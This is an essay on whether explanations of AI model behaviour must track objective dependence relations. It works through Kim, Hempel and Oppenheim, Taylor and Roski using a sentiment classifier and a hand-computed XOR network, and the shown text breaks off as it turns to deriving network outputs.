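# Must an Explanation of an AI Model's Behaviour Track an Objective Relation?

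## What an explanation of a model's behaviour consists of

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour is an answer to why the model produced a certain output, or why its outputs follow a certain pattern. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of machine learning, look for such answers by studying what trained models compute. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what an explanation is and what makes one correct. Explanatory realists hold that an explanation is correct only if an objective dependence relation, such as causation, holds between the things it cites. Explanatory irrealists deny this and hold that something is an explanation because of our statements, theories or interests.

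A case from Mueller's *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, shows how two explanations of one output can differ. A sentiment classifier, a program that labels sentences as positive or negative, labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative. Suppose a film reviewer and an engineer both explain the positive label. The reviewer says that the sentence praises the film and that the program labels praise as positive. The engineer has opened the program and found a short list of words with a label for each, including "great" as positive. Both explanations fit both labels, but they predict different labels for "The movie was not great". The reviewer's rule predicts negative, but the program labels the sentence positive because it contains "great".

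One extra test is enough to show that the reviewer's rule is wrong. A harder case is a rule that predicts every output a model could give but leaves out the steps that produce them. A realist will want to know what in the model corresponds to the rule, while an irrealist may consider the explanation complete without that.

### The parts of an explanation

The *explanandum* is what someone wants explained, and the *explanans* consists of the statements offered to explain it. In Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 definitions, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the explanandum is a sentence describing the phenomenon and the explanans is a class of sentences that account for it. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, lets the explanandum be the event itself. If a window shattered because someone threw a rock at it, the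 shattering is the explanandum and the explanans cites the throw. The *explanatory relation* is whatever connects the two so that one explains the other. Here it is causation, though Räz allows for structural, statistical and mathematical explanations that rest on other relations.

A *truth-maker* is the thing or fact in the world that makes a statement true. In "the window broke because someone threw a rock", the throw makes it true that someone threw a rock, and the breakage makes it true that the window broke. All sides in this debate accept both of these truth-makers but disagree about the "because". Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher best known for work on the mind, thought that the "because" needs an objective relation between the two events, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kim, Jaegwon (1934–)*.

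Specifying the explanandum takes some care in machine learning. Räz distinguishes the system in the world that the data describe, the dataset, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes this function, and the optimisation procedure that trained the model. An explanation of why a model gave one particular output usually draws on the trained model alone. An explanation of why a model does well on images that were not in its training data concerns the whole function, and may have to cite the training too. People who seem to disagree about an explanation have sometimes just chosen different explananda. In the classifier's case, someone who asks why "great" is on the list at all wants an answer about the programmer.

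### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Explanation" can mean an act that a speaker performs for an audience, or the content that the act conveys. In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Craver (2014) imagines a teacher, Jon, who lectures on the action potential, the electrical pulse by which nerve cells signal. In one version, Jon tells the class that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse, and the students follow the lecture and repeat it in the exam. In another, everything Jon says is accurate, but the students leave confused. Whether a lecture succeeds as communication is therefore a separate question from whether its content is true.

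So what makes an explanation correct is separate from what makes it good for a given person, and this is also true of explanations of models. A full record of the values that a credit-scoring model computed may be correct but useless to an applicant whom the bank turned down, while a short, plausible reason may satisfy the applicant but be false.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing an explanation is. Craver points out that people also say that the flow of sodium and potassium ions explains the action potential, a sentence that mentions no speaker, audience or text. Explanations in this sense are portions of the world, neither true nor false. Bokulich rejects this view in *Representing and Explaining*. Craver wants a theory of explanation to separate good explanations from bad ones and to distinguish explanation from other scientific achievements. Bokulich replaces "explanations"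 with "causes" in these requirements, and the theory then has to separate good causes from bad ones and count causation as a scientific achievement. She concludes that explanations are representations that scientists construct.

The substitution does show that Craver uses one word in two ways, although he had already listed the word's ambiguities. The two are closer on correctness than their labels suggest. Craver holds that a representation conveys explanatory information only when it describes the right structures in the world, and Bokulich holds that to explain is to get something right about how the world is. Bokulich also notes that the choice of usage doesn't depend on any particular theory of how explanations work. Someone who thinks that explanations succeed by tracing causes can call either the causes or the tracing "the explanation". The representational usage is more useful for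 AI models because people want to ask whether an explanation is faithful to a network, and that question makes sense for a diagram or a sentence but not for a weight.

### Two senses of "epistemic"

Philosophers often call the rivals of realism "epistemic", and the word covers two different claims.

On one view, to explain something is to derive it, or to show that it was to be expected. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a history of a debate he took part in, Salmon attributes this view to Hempel, for whom an explanation is an argument whose conclusion is the thing being explained. Salmon groups with it theories that measure explanation by the information it transmits and theories that treat it as an answer to a question. On the opposing view, which Salmon calls "ontic", we explain an event by fitting it into causal or lawful patterns that exist in the world independently of our explanations.

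Hempel seems not to have noticed that he described explanation in two different ways. Salmon observes that Hempel's long 1965 essay begins by describing an explanation as an argument that the phenomenon was to be expected, and ends by describing it as showing how phenomena fit into a network of laws. A phenomenon can fit a law without being expected. In the philosopher Peter Railton's example, a spontaneous radioactive decay may conform exactly to a statistical law and still be so improbable that nobody had reason to expect it.

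The other claim is that whether an explanation is correct depends on what some knower already knows or believes. Hempel's deductive explanations don't depend on this, since whether a conclusion follows from true premises is the same whoever is asking. His explanations of single events by statistical laws do. For example, a patient with a streptococcus infection takes penicillin and recovers. For Hempel, the recovery is explained by the fact that most such patients recover, which made it probable. But if we add that this strain resists penicillin, the recovery becomes improbable. Hempel dealt with such cases by defining the probability relative to the background knowledge of the scientists concerned. Craver reports that the philosopher Alberto Coffa considered this a serious flaw in the account.

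Showing that an explanation's correctness cannot vary with the person asking does not refute the view that explaining is deriving. Realists can accept that which correct facts are worth mentioning depends on the audience's needs, as long as the facts' correctness does not. The reviewer's rule about praise is epistemic in the sense that a user can predict the label from it, but this doesn't show whether the rule's correctness varies from user to user.

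### What is inside a neural network

The classifier's word list was easy to read because a person wrote it. Most current AI models are neural networks, and nobody writes their contents. *Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2024), builds up a network from a single computing unit. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the products together with a constant called the *bias*, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation*. Units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer passes its activations to the next. The layers between input and output are called *hidden* layers. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

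A *circuit* is a part of a network that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. In an *intervention*, a researcher changes an internal value of the network and observes the effect on later values.

A researcher with a copy of the model can read every weight and record every activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with the brain, whose internal states are much harder to reach, but still concludes that nobody fully understands how these models work. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so there is no document explaining what a given weight is for. Labelling the units one by one is also of limited use, because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer. A single behaviour may also depend on many components,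 so researchers can correctly identify one that retrieves facts about Paris and miss others that do the same job.

Even if networks were tidy, a complete list of a model's weights would not by itself explain its output. Anyone with the list can calculate the exact output for any input, but a person who asks why the model gave an output already knows what the output was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theories of explanation allow that a set of claims can be true, accurate and well supported without explaining anything of interest, as with the description of a species in a bird guide. A list of several billion weights is much like that description. It does not identify which weights mattered to the output or how the output would have changed if they had been different, which is usually what people want to know.

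### A network with two inputs

Jurafsky and Martin also present a network small enough to work through by hand, which they take from a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each of which is 0 or 1, and two hidden units, *h1* and *h2*. The fixed function in the hidden units is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive number as it is and turns anything else into 0, so that ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0). The network computes:

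- *h1* = ReLU(*a* + *b*)
- *h2* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)
- *y* = *h1* − 2·*h2*

The textbook version applies ReLU to the output as well, which makes no difference to any of the four possible inputs.

| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | *h1* | *h2* | *y* = *h1* − 2·*h2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows cover every possible input, and *y* is 1 in the two rows where *a* and *b* differ and 0 in the two where they match. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR.

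The network needs its hidden layer because no single threshold unit can compute XOR, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969. Such a unit outputs 1 when *w1*·*a* + *w2*·*b* + *c* > 0 and 0 otherwise, where *w1* and *w2* are its weights and *c* is its bias. To get all four rows right, it would need *c* ≤ 0, *w2* + *c* > 0, *w1* + *c* > 0 and *w1* + *w2* + *c* ≤ 0. Adding the two middle conditions gives *w1* + *w2* + 2*c* > 0, so *w1* + *w2* + *c* > −*c* ≥ 0, which contradicts the last condition. The same inequalities rule out a single ReLU unit. A network built from such units therefore has to compute an intermediate result between the inputs and the output, and an explanation can describe that result correctly or incorrectly.

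Suppose that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the network outputs 1, and someone asks why. An engineer might cite the mechanism. The inputs add up to 1, which makes *h1* equal to 1. The sum does not exceed 1, so *h2* stays at 0. The output unit therefore has nothing to subtract, and *y* is 1. A user who has only watched the network run might instead cite the rule that the output is 1 whenever the inputs differ. This rule holds for all four possible inputs, so no further input could prove the user wrong, as "The movie was not great" did the reviewer. But only the mechanism can be used to predict what happens when a researcher changes a hidden unit. If the researcher sets *h2* to 1 and leaves the inputs at 1 and 0, *y* falls to −1.

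The rule still has something in its favour. Nine numbers define the network: four weights of 1 into the hidden units, hidden biases of 0 and −1, weights of 1 and −2 into the output, and an output bias of 0. A person could check them all without noticing that the output marks whether two inputs differ. A realist need not dismiss the rule either. Flipping one input always flips the output, so the user has reported a real dependence of *y* on whether the inputs differ. But the user has not reported any of the steps in between. Neither hidden unit responds to difference as such, because both depend only on the sum *a* + *b*, and the hidden layer's output is therefore the same for inputs of 0 and 1 as for inputs of 1 and 0.

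## Kim's view that an objective relation makes an explanation correct

Jaegwon Kim set out explanatory realism in two papers, *Explanatory Realism, Causal Realism, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1988) and *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989), and extended it in *Explanatory knowledge and metaphysical dependence* (1994). In these papers he described the objective relation that he thought must hold for a "because" statement to be true.

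### Statements and events

Kim uses capital letters for statements and small letters for events. The statement C, the explanans, describes the event *c*, and the statement E, the explanandum, describes the event *e*. In an example from Moore (2016), *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, a fire causes smoke, so C describes the fire and E describes the smoke. Unlike the fire, C can be a premise in an argument but cannot produce smoke.

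Kim held in 1988 that C explains E in virtue of some objective relation R between *c* and *e*. "Explains" relates the statements C and E, while R relates the events they describe, such as a fire and its smoke, and would do so even if nobody had ever described them. Kim called R the "objective correlate" of the explanation and compared explanations with beliefs. An explanation is correct if it depicts R correctly, just as a belief is true if it depicts the facts correctly, so R is the explanation's truth-maker. The comparison also allows for degrees of correctness, since one explanation can depict R more accurately than another.

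An explanatory irrealist denies that C needs R in order to explain E. Taylor (2018) points out in *Against explanatory realism* that irrealists can still require C and E to be true, and can cite causes. They deny only that an explanation succeeds because it cites a cause. A realist and an irrealist may therefore give the same explanation of the smoke but disagree about why it is a good one.

### Which relations can make an explanation correct

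In 1988 Kim thought it obvious that causation was at least an important case of R and perhaps the only one. By 1994 he was writing of various kinds of dependence relations, including the dependence of a whole on its parts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Explanation*, a vase is fragile because of its crystalline microstructure. A spark comes before the fire it causes, but the vase has its microstructure and its fragility at the same time. Many later realists add *grounding*, in which a more fundamental fact gives rise to a less fundamental one without causing it. For instance, Socrates's cloak has a colour because it is green.

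According to Taylor, Kim took dependence to be objective, asymmetric and transitive. Objective means that it does not vary with what anyone thinks or wants to know. Asymmetric means that if smoke depends on a fire, the fire does not depend on the smoke. Transitive means that if an alarm depends on that smoke, it also depends on the fire.

Kim left out *supervenience*, although he had once championed it. Facts of kind A supervene on facts of kind B when there can be no difference in A without some difference in B. For example, the outputs of the two-input network supervene on its inputs, because two runs with the same inputs cannot have different outputs. Kim called supervenience a "surface" relation. It is a pattern that suggests some dependence lies behind it, and only that dependence would explain anything.

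Kovacs, in *The myth of the myth of supervenience*, doubts that anyone has a principled reason for drawing the line there. Philosophers often complain that supervenience is not asymmetric, but he shows that a small amendment to the definition makes it so. He also observes that a relation can have the right form and explain nothing. His example is having a smaller mass than something, which is objective, asymmetric and transitive, as Kim required. Yet nobody can explain anything about a table by pointing out that a cup has a smaller mass.

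Kim therefore needs some further condition on R. Taylor includes one in her list of what most realists accept, namely that a thing that determines another is *responsible* for it. But "is responsible for" is close in meaning to "explains", so defining R that way would be circular. The problem is less serious for causation than for the other relations, because researchers can often find out by intervention whether one thing depends on another without first deciding what explains what.

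### What a person who has an explanation knows

Kim also asked what a person gains in moving from knowing that something happened to knowing why it happened. He answered that the person learns one more true proposition, of the form "*e* happened because of *c*". Grimm reports in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* that Kim thought realism entailed this answer. If R is a fact about the world, then having an explanation means knowing that fact. An irrealist cannot appeal to such a fact and has to explain the gain in another way, perhaps by how well the person's beliefs now fit together.

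Grimm discusses an objection from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy believes the chief, who is a reliable source, so he seems to know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows the cause without understanding why the house burned down.

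Grimm replies that there are two ways of knowing a cause. He compares someone who accepts from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 with someone who sees that the sum could not be anything else. The boy is like the person with the calculator. To understand the fire, he would have to grasp the dependence itself. *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* (Grimm, 2005) describes this grasp as an ability to anticipate how a change in one thing would change another. The boy can't tell whether the house would have survived if the electricity had been off.

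The case is consistent with Kim's claim about correctness, because the wiring makes what the boy says correct. But it suggests that Kim's account of what we know is incomplete. Kim seems to have been aware of this. In 1994 he complained that existing theories of explanation didn't look much like theories of understanding, and he admitted that "one scarcely knows where to begin" in giving a usable account of understanding.

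### Whether true statements are enough

Kim favoured realism about explanation partly because it follows naturally from realism about causation. Someone who believes in real causes but denies that explanations must track them gives up an intuitive connection between causing and explaining. Kim also thought that realism made sense of the way explanations simplify and unify what we know, and he drew from it the principle that an event can have no more than one complete and independent explanation. These points give an irrealist who already doubts the connection little reason to accept realism. Realists have a better argument in explanations that are wrong even though every statement in them is true.

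*In defence of explanatory realism* (Roski, 2021) describes a case in which a footballer makes a harmful tackle, and the rules require the referee to send off anyone who does this. The referee does not see the tackle but sends the player off for some other reason. It is true that the player made the tackle, that the rule exists and that the referee sent the player off, but false that the referee did so because of the tackle.

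An irrealist can reply that this explanation leaves a statement out. If it had to include "the referee acted on the tackle", it would contain a falsehood, and a requirement of truth would be enough to reject it. But that statement concerns what led the referee to act, so an irrealist who requires it is relying on a causal relation. The irrealist could instead require a further truth that doesn't mention causes, such as a law from which E follows, as Hempel did. The football case shows that a correct explanation needs more than the truth of C and E, and causation is the obvious addition here, but the case doesn't show that every correct explanation needs an objective relation of this kind.

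An explanation may not need to be entirely true. *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism* defends the realist view that a successful explanation has to get dependence relations approximately right, and that it matters much less whether it is right about what sorts of things exist. One of its examples is the hypothesis that the symptoms of schizophrenia depend on excessive pruning of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. On this view, the hypothesis explains the symptoms only if they do depend, at least roughly, on the pruning.

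### A weaker form of realism

Kim's claim was weaker in 1989 than in 1988. In 1988 he wrote that C explains E *in virtue of* R. In 1989 he wrote that C is a correct explanation of E *only if* *c* really caused *e*. The later claim gives only a necessary condition. For example, a figure must have four sides to be a square, but having four sides doesn't make it a square.

Roski defends only a necessary condition, which he labels (ER). Put a little more formally than he puts it:

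- (ER) If the propositions Γ explain the proposition φ, then Γ carry information about one or more things *x*, φ is about a thing *y*, and *x* productively determines *y*.

Roski uses *productive determination* for any relation in which some things bring others about or make them the case, his main examples being causation and grounding. An irrealist could accept (ER) by holding that every explanation happens to carry information about such a relation but succeeds for a different reason. Roski notes that the irrealist cannot do this if (ER) states part of what it is to be an explanation, because explanations would then hold partly in virtue of the determination relation.

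He uses a raindrop case to show why (ER) gives only a necessary condition. Suzy throws a rock at a window. A raindrop hits the rock in flight and shifts its path very slightly, but the rock would have smashed the window anyway. Many theories of causation count the raindrop's impact among the causes of the breakage. Yet "because a raindrop hit the rock" is a poor answer to why the window broke. It would be a good answer to why the window broke at exactly that spot.

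So R holds between the raindrop's impact and the breakage, but the statement about the raindrop does not explain why the window broke. If Kim meant that R alone makes C an explanans for E, he would have to deny that the impact was a cause. Some other realists add the condition that a cause must have made a difference to the event, which they regard as an objective matter. Others add an epistemic condition, so that the raindrop is irrelevant in most contexts but could be relevant in a far-fetched one. A few say that the raindrop does explain the breakage, but badly.

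A realist can add an epistemic condition and remain a realist. The inquirer's interests can then make a cause irrelevant, but under (ER) they can't make something explain the breakage if it played no part in it.

Realists also disagree about how much information is enough. Taylor describes the philosopher David Lewis's view that any information about an event's causal history partly explains the event, including information about what was not part of that history. If an ambassador dies at a reception and a CIA agent is there by coincidence, Lewis counts the coincidence as part of an explanation of the death. Roski thinks this view is too generous. In his example, a gambler called Sam wonders why he has always won at roulette when wearing his pink tuxedo. Someone who convinces Sam that the tuxedo had no influence on the wheel has removed his puzzlement but has not explained his winnings.

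### Taylor's counterexamples

Taylor argues that realism is false even in its weaker forms. She looks for ways of explaining that people regularly use in science, law, medicine and elsewhere, but that give no information about what determines the explanandum. Roski formulated (ER) in reply to her.

Explanation by analogy is one of these. Doctors explain the thyroid to patients by comparing it to a thermostat, and physicists have explained gases by comparing them to collections of billiard balls. Taylor's own example is a furnace that maintains a temperature of 68°F. Someone who knows nothing about furnaces asks why it does so and receives this answer:

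1. The furnace is like a person, and the setting on its thermostat is like a person's desire.
2. People always try to get what they desire.
3. In the same way, the furnace tries to maintain the temperature on the thermostat, which is 68°F.
4. That is why it maintains 68°F.

Taylor accepts this as an explanation. She anticipates the reply that it gives causal information, and objects that the two mechanisms are extremely different. A person's desires work through the brain, while the furnace works by circulating heated air or water.

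Roski answers that anyone who follows the explanation learns that the temperature depends on the thermostat's setting, which is a causal fact. The listener also learns from the comparison that the furnace itself adjusts its output to its surroundings to stay at one temperature. This is not very specific, but neither is "someone threw a rock at it", which can be a good explanation of a broken window. Roski adds that (ER) may apply only to the explanans as a whole, so some parts of it could just help the listener see why the causal information in other parts matters.

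A variation on Taylor's case supports Kim's view. Suppose the thermostat is broken and the burner is stuck at a level that happens to balance the heat escaping from the house. The temperature is still 68°F, as someone who hears the analogy would expect, but the analogy is now false. If somebody opens a window, the temperature will fall and the furnace will not produce more heat. The analogy fits a working furnace but not a stuck one because only the working furnace's output depends on the temperature of the house.

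The footballer example also comes from Taylor, but in her version the referee sees the tackle. She argues that the rule explains why the player had to leave the field, that rules don't cause anything, and that in some contexts adding that the referee enforced the rule doesn't improve the explanation. Roski replies with the version in which the referee misses the tackle. He argues that people who cite the rule convey, without saying so, that the referee enforced it, and that the explanation is false if the referee didn't. The addition seems unnecessary only because the listener has already understood it. Roski deals separately with the question of why it was *correct* to send the player off. The rule answers that question by grounding the correctness of the decision, and (ER) allows for grounding.

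Statistical rules are harder for realists to account for. Taylor takes an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and sparsely populated, and so are the counties with the highest rates. This is because extreme results are more common in small samples. Suppose everyone in the country has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a disease. A county of 1,000 people should expect one case, but about 37% of such counties will have none and about 8% will have three or more. A county of 100,000 should expect 100 cases and will almost never have none or 300. Taylor argues that the rule about small samples explains the pattern without any information about what causes cancer.

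Roski denies that it is an explanation, because people who ask about the pattern assume that living in a thinly populated county affects the risk of cancer, and the statistical rule shows that this is unfounded. He cites Kahneman, who also concluded that "there is nothing to explain". This reply works if the question is why one particular county has a high rate, since the rule doesn't explain why those residents fell ill. It is less convincing if the question is why the extreme rates are in small counties. If a state merged its small counties into large ones, most of the extreme rates would disappear, although nobody's risk of cancer had changed. So the spread of the rates depends on county size. A realist might do better to accept the explanation and count this mathematical dependence as a case of R. But it is doubtful whether such a dependence is "productive" in Roski's sense, and he leaves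 explanations within mathematics aside.

Roski has a stronger reply to Taylor's other statistical example, the central limit theorem, which states that the averages of large samples follow a bell-shaped curve under certain conditions. Taylor holds that the theorem can explain why the averages of many dice throws follow such a curve. Roski points out that the theorem applies only if the throws are independent, so anyone who cites it conveys that the throws have next to no influence on each other. If somebody had rigged the dice and they produced the same curve by accident, the theorem would not explain it.

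Taylor also considers explanations by *reductio ad absurdum*, in which we show that something is true by deriving an impossibility from its denial. Her example is the fact that there is a lowest possible temperature. At constant pressure, an ideal gas with volume *V*₀ at 0°C has volume *V* = *V*₀(1 + *t*/273.15) at *t* degrees Celsius. The volume is zero at −273.15°C and would be negative at any lower temperature, which is impossible, so there is no lower temperature. Taylor argues that the gas law neither causes nor grounds this fact.

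Roski suggests that the gas law limits what can happen to any gas as it cools, and so carries information about causes after all. He admits that the example is harder to handle if it is read as "there is no lower temperature because there couldn't be one", since that explanation includes nothing about what gases do. He is inclined to say that it isn't an explanation, because anyone who hears it will naturally ask why there couldn't be one. Taylor helps his case by conceding that the facts about gases look more like consequences of there being a lowest temperature than like grounds for it. If so, the argument gives us a reason to believe that there is a lowest temperature, but may not explain why there is one. Taylor still holds that showing that something could not have been otherwise does give a reason why it is so.

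She considers her last example a problem for realists, not a counterexample. Someone tosses a fair coin 20 times and gets no heads, which has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. Someone else tosses it 20 times and gets at least one head. If the tosses are truly random, the explanation is the same in both cases: the number of tosses, their independence and the even chance of heads on each. Most philosophers think a ground guarantees what it grounds. If so, grounding can't be the relation behind both explanations, because the same facts can't guarantee opposite results. A realist can still appeal to causes that only make their effects probable. Roski sets these cases aside for that reason.

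Taylor leans towards *explanatory pluralism*, the view that some explanations succeed by giving information about determination and others succeed in different ways. Roski's replies on analogies and football considerably weaken the case for pluralism, but the cancer rates still give it some support. The choice between realism and pluralism matters for explaining neural networks. If realism is true, any correct explanation of a network's behaviour describes a dependence that researchers can look for. A pluralist can't conclude that there is such a dependence without first settling what kind of explanation it is.

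### The relation in the two-input network

Suppose again that the two-input network receives the inputs 1 and 0 and outputs 1. The engineer's C is "*h1* is 1 and *h2* is 0", and E is "*y* is 1". The events *c* and *e* are the corresponding states of the machine that runs the network. R is the causal dependence of the output on the hidden values, and it runs in only one direction. Setting *h2* to 1 changes *y*, but overwriting *y* changes neither hidden unit. R therefore differs from the equation *y* = *h1* − 2·*h2*, which remains true when rearranged as *h1* = *y* + 2·*h2*.

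The user's explanation, that the output is 1 because the inputs differ, also describes a real dependence, so both explanations satisfy (ER). A third person might say that the output is 1 because the 1 came first and the 0 second. The 1 did come first and the output is 1, but swapping the inputs would change neither the hidden values nor the output. A realist can reject this explanation because no relation R holds between the order of the inputs and the output.

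R would be a different relation if the question were why the network computes XOR at all. An engineer would answer by citing the weights, the biases and the way the units connect. The network's ability to compute XOR depends on these parts and features as the vase's fragility depends on its microstructure, not as a later effect depends on its cause.

The network also gives a reason to doubt Kim's assumption that dependence is always transitive. When the inputs change from 0 and 0 to 1 and 1, *h1* rises from 0 to 2 and *h2* from 0 to 1, but *y* stays at 0, because 2 − 2·1 = 0. The new value of *h1* depends on the change in the inputs. The output depends on that value too, since setting *h1* back to 0 while *h2* stays at 1 would give a *y* of −2. But the output does not depend on whether the inputs are both 0 or both 1. If R requires that a cause make a difference to its effect, R is not transitive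 in this network. A realist could keep R transitive by counting every link in the chain as a cause, but would then have to count the change in the inputs as a cause of an output that would have been 0 anyway, much as in the example of the raindrop and the window.

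## Explanation as derivation from laws

Kim looked for the explanatory relation among events, whereas forty years earlier *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) had placed it among statements. On this account, we explain an event by deducing a description of it from general laws and facts about the circumstances. Philosophers call this the *deductive-nomological model*, where "nomological" means roughly "lawful".

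One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. Heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra space. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands much more than the glass did, and its level rises. Part of this explanans describes *antecedent conditions*, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury. The rest consists of laws about how much mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together, these statements entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

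Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation:

- The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans includes at least one general law, and the derivation needs it.
- Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
- Every statement in the explanans is true.

They considered requiring only that an explanation have strong evidence, not that it be true. But then an explanation could be correct while the evidence favoured it and stop being correct when new evidence counted against it. They thought it more natural to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

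Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, so an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who knew the explanans beforehand could have predicted the event from it. Many everyday explanations fail this test. Someone might say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. Hempel and Oppenheim regarded such explanations as incomplete. Some are easy to complete, such as the explanation that a lump of sugar disappeared because it was put in hot tea.

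The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that people can explain things without citing any law. If my knee hits the desk and the inkwell tips over, I know why the ink spilled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel replied that anyone who says the knee *caused* the spill tacitly claims that some law connects the two. But few people could state this law, and it is hard to see how a law I don't know could help me understand the spill. Hempel may not have needed the law to help me understand it. In *Hempel on scientific understanding*, Hu (2021) attributes to Hempel the view that understanding depends on a person's beliefs and abilities, while the quality of an explanation is as objective as that of a mathematical proof.

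### Is the account irrealist?

Entailment holds between statements, not events, so the relation Hempel and Oppenheim describe is not Kim's R. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* classes Hempel's theory as epistemic because the theory deals only with logical form and mentions no physical connection between the explanandum and the facts that explain it.

This may not follow, because the laws must also be true. Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that antecedent conditions "cause" an event in the sense that, according to some law, an event of that kind happens whenever conditions of that kind occur. If causation is only this, a fire and its smoke are objectively related, as instances of a true regularity. Hempel would then be a realist with an undemanding view of R. But Kim required R to be asymmetric, and many regularities hold in both directions.

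The account also needs to say what makes a generalisation a law. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, supposes it is true both that no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kg and that no sphere of enriched uranium does. The uranium statement is a law, since a few kilograms are enough to start a runaway chain reaction. The gold statement is true only because nobody has made such a sphere. Yet both have the same logical form, and Salmon concludes that Hempel and Oppenheim failed to distinguish them. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite thought that laws differ from accidental generalisations only in the role they play in our thinking. If so, whether a derivation explains anything depends partly on us, and the account is irrealist. If the difference instead lies in the world, the account contains a realist element that Hempel and Oppenheim did not manage to define.

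### The flagpole and the hexed salt

When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height *h* on level ground casts a shadow of length *s* = *h*/tan θ. At 45°, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this derivation seems to explain the shadow. We can also rearrange the equation as *h* = *s*·tan θ and derive the pole's height from the shadow's length. This second derivation also meets all four conditions, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Sawing two metres off the pole would shorten the shadow, whereas the shadow's length changes all afternoon without affecting the pole.

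Hempel and Oppenheim described antecedent conditions as holding before the event or at the same time. This would rule out explaining the pole's height by tomorrow's shadow, but not by today's. It also wouldn't rule out another standard example, in which a barometer falls rapidly before a storm arrives. With a suitable law, we can derive the storm from the barometer's fall, but the fall doesn't cause the storm.

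Henry Kyburg's example of hexed salt raises a different problem. A witch touches some table salt with her wand, and the salt dissolves when somebody puts it in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, because all salt does. From this generalisation and the fact that the witch hexed the salt, it follows that the salt will dissolve in water. The derivation is valid and its premises are true, but the hexing is irrelevant to why the salt dissolves.

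According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel responded that such cases raise purely pragmatic issues. On his view, the derivation from the shadow is an explanation, though perhaps not one that anybody can use. But a surveyor who can't climb the pole might find it very useful, since it would tell them that the pole is 10 metres tall, though not why. The result of sawing the pole also doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, so the two derivations differ in more than their usefulness. Hempel could insist that this difference concerns causation, not explanation, but his theory would then leave out much of what people want to know when they ask why. Bas van Fraassen later developed the pragmatic response by making relevance part of the question.

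Wieland and Weber (2010) describe causation as the most popular tool for solving the asymmetry problem. Hempel could not simply add causation to his conditions, because he wanted to analyse it in terms of laws, and the same law connects the pole with the shadow in both directions.

### Unification

Michael Friedman in 1974 and Philip Kitcher in 1989 proposed that science explains by unifying, which means deriving many phenomena from few assumptions. Their theory keeps derivation and does not take causation as basic. Kitcher described unification using *argument patterns*, which are arguments with blanks and instructions for filling them in. On his account, the best way to organise what scientists believe is the one that derives the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns. A derivation explains something only if its pattern belongs to this best set.

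This deals fairly well with the hexed salt. A pattern based on "all hexed salt dissolves" doesn't cover ordinary salt, and it gives us no new conclusions if we already have "all salt dissolves". Kitcher treated the flagpole in a similar way. We already derive the sizes of poles, mountains and stars from how they formed and what has happened to them since. A pattern that derives sizes from shadows would add no new conclusions, and if we used it instead, we couldn't derive the sizes of objects that cast no suitable shadow.

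But this answer works only because some objects cast too few shadows. If every object cast enough of them, the shadow pattern might work just as well, but shadows would still not explain sizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a clearer case, taken from a 1992 paper by Barnes. With Newton's laws, we can derive the future positions of the planets from their present positions, velocities and masses, and we can also derive their present positions from the same sort of information about the future. Both derivations use the same laws, and there are as many of one as of the other. Yet we ordinarily think that the present explains the future and not the reverse.

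Kitcher wanted to recover our ordinary causal judgements from unification, so he could not reply, as another unificationist might, that explanation has no direction in fundamental physics. He held that there is no independent causal order for explanations to capture, which makes him an irrealist in Kim's sense. Barnes's case suggests that unification cannot supply the explanatory direction he needed.

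### Deriving the output of a network

Neural networks seem ideal for explanation by derivation, because the weights and the input together determine the output. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that networks are therefore explainable by the same standards as anything else in science. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades breast density, a risk factor for cancer, into four categories from mammograms. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in a clinic it agreed with experts 90% of the time.

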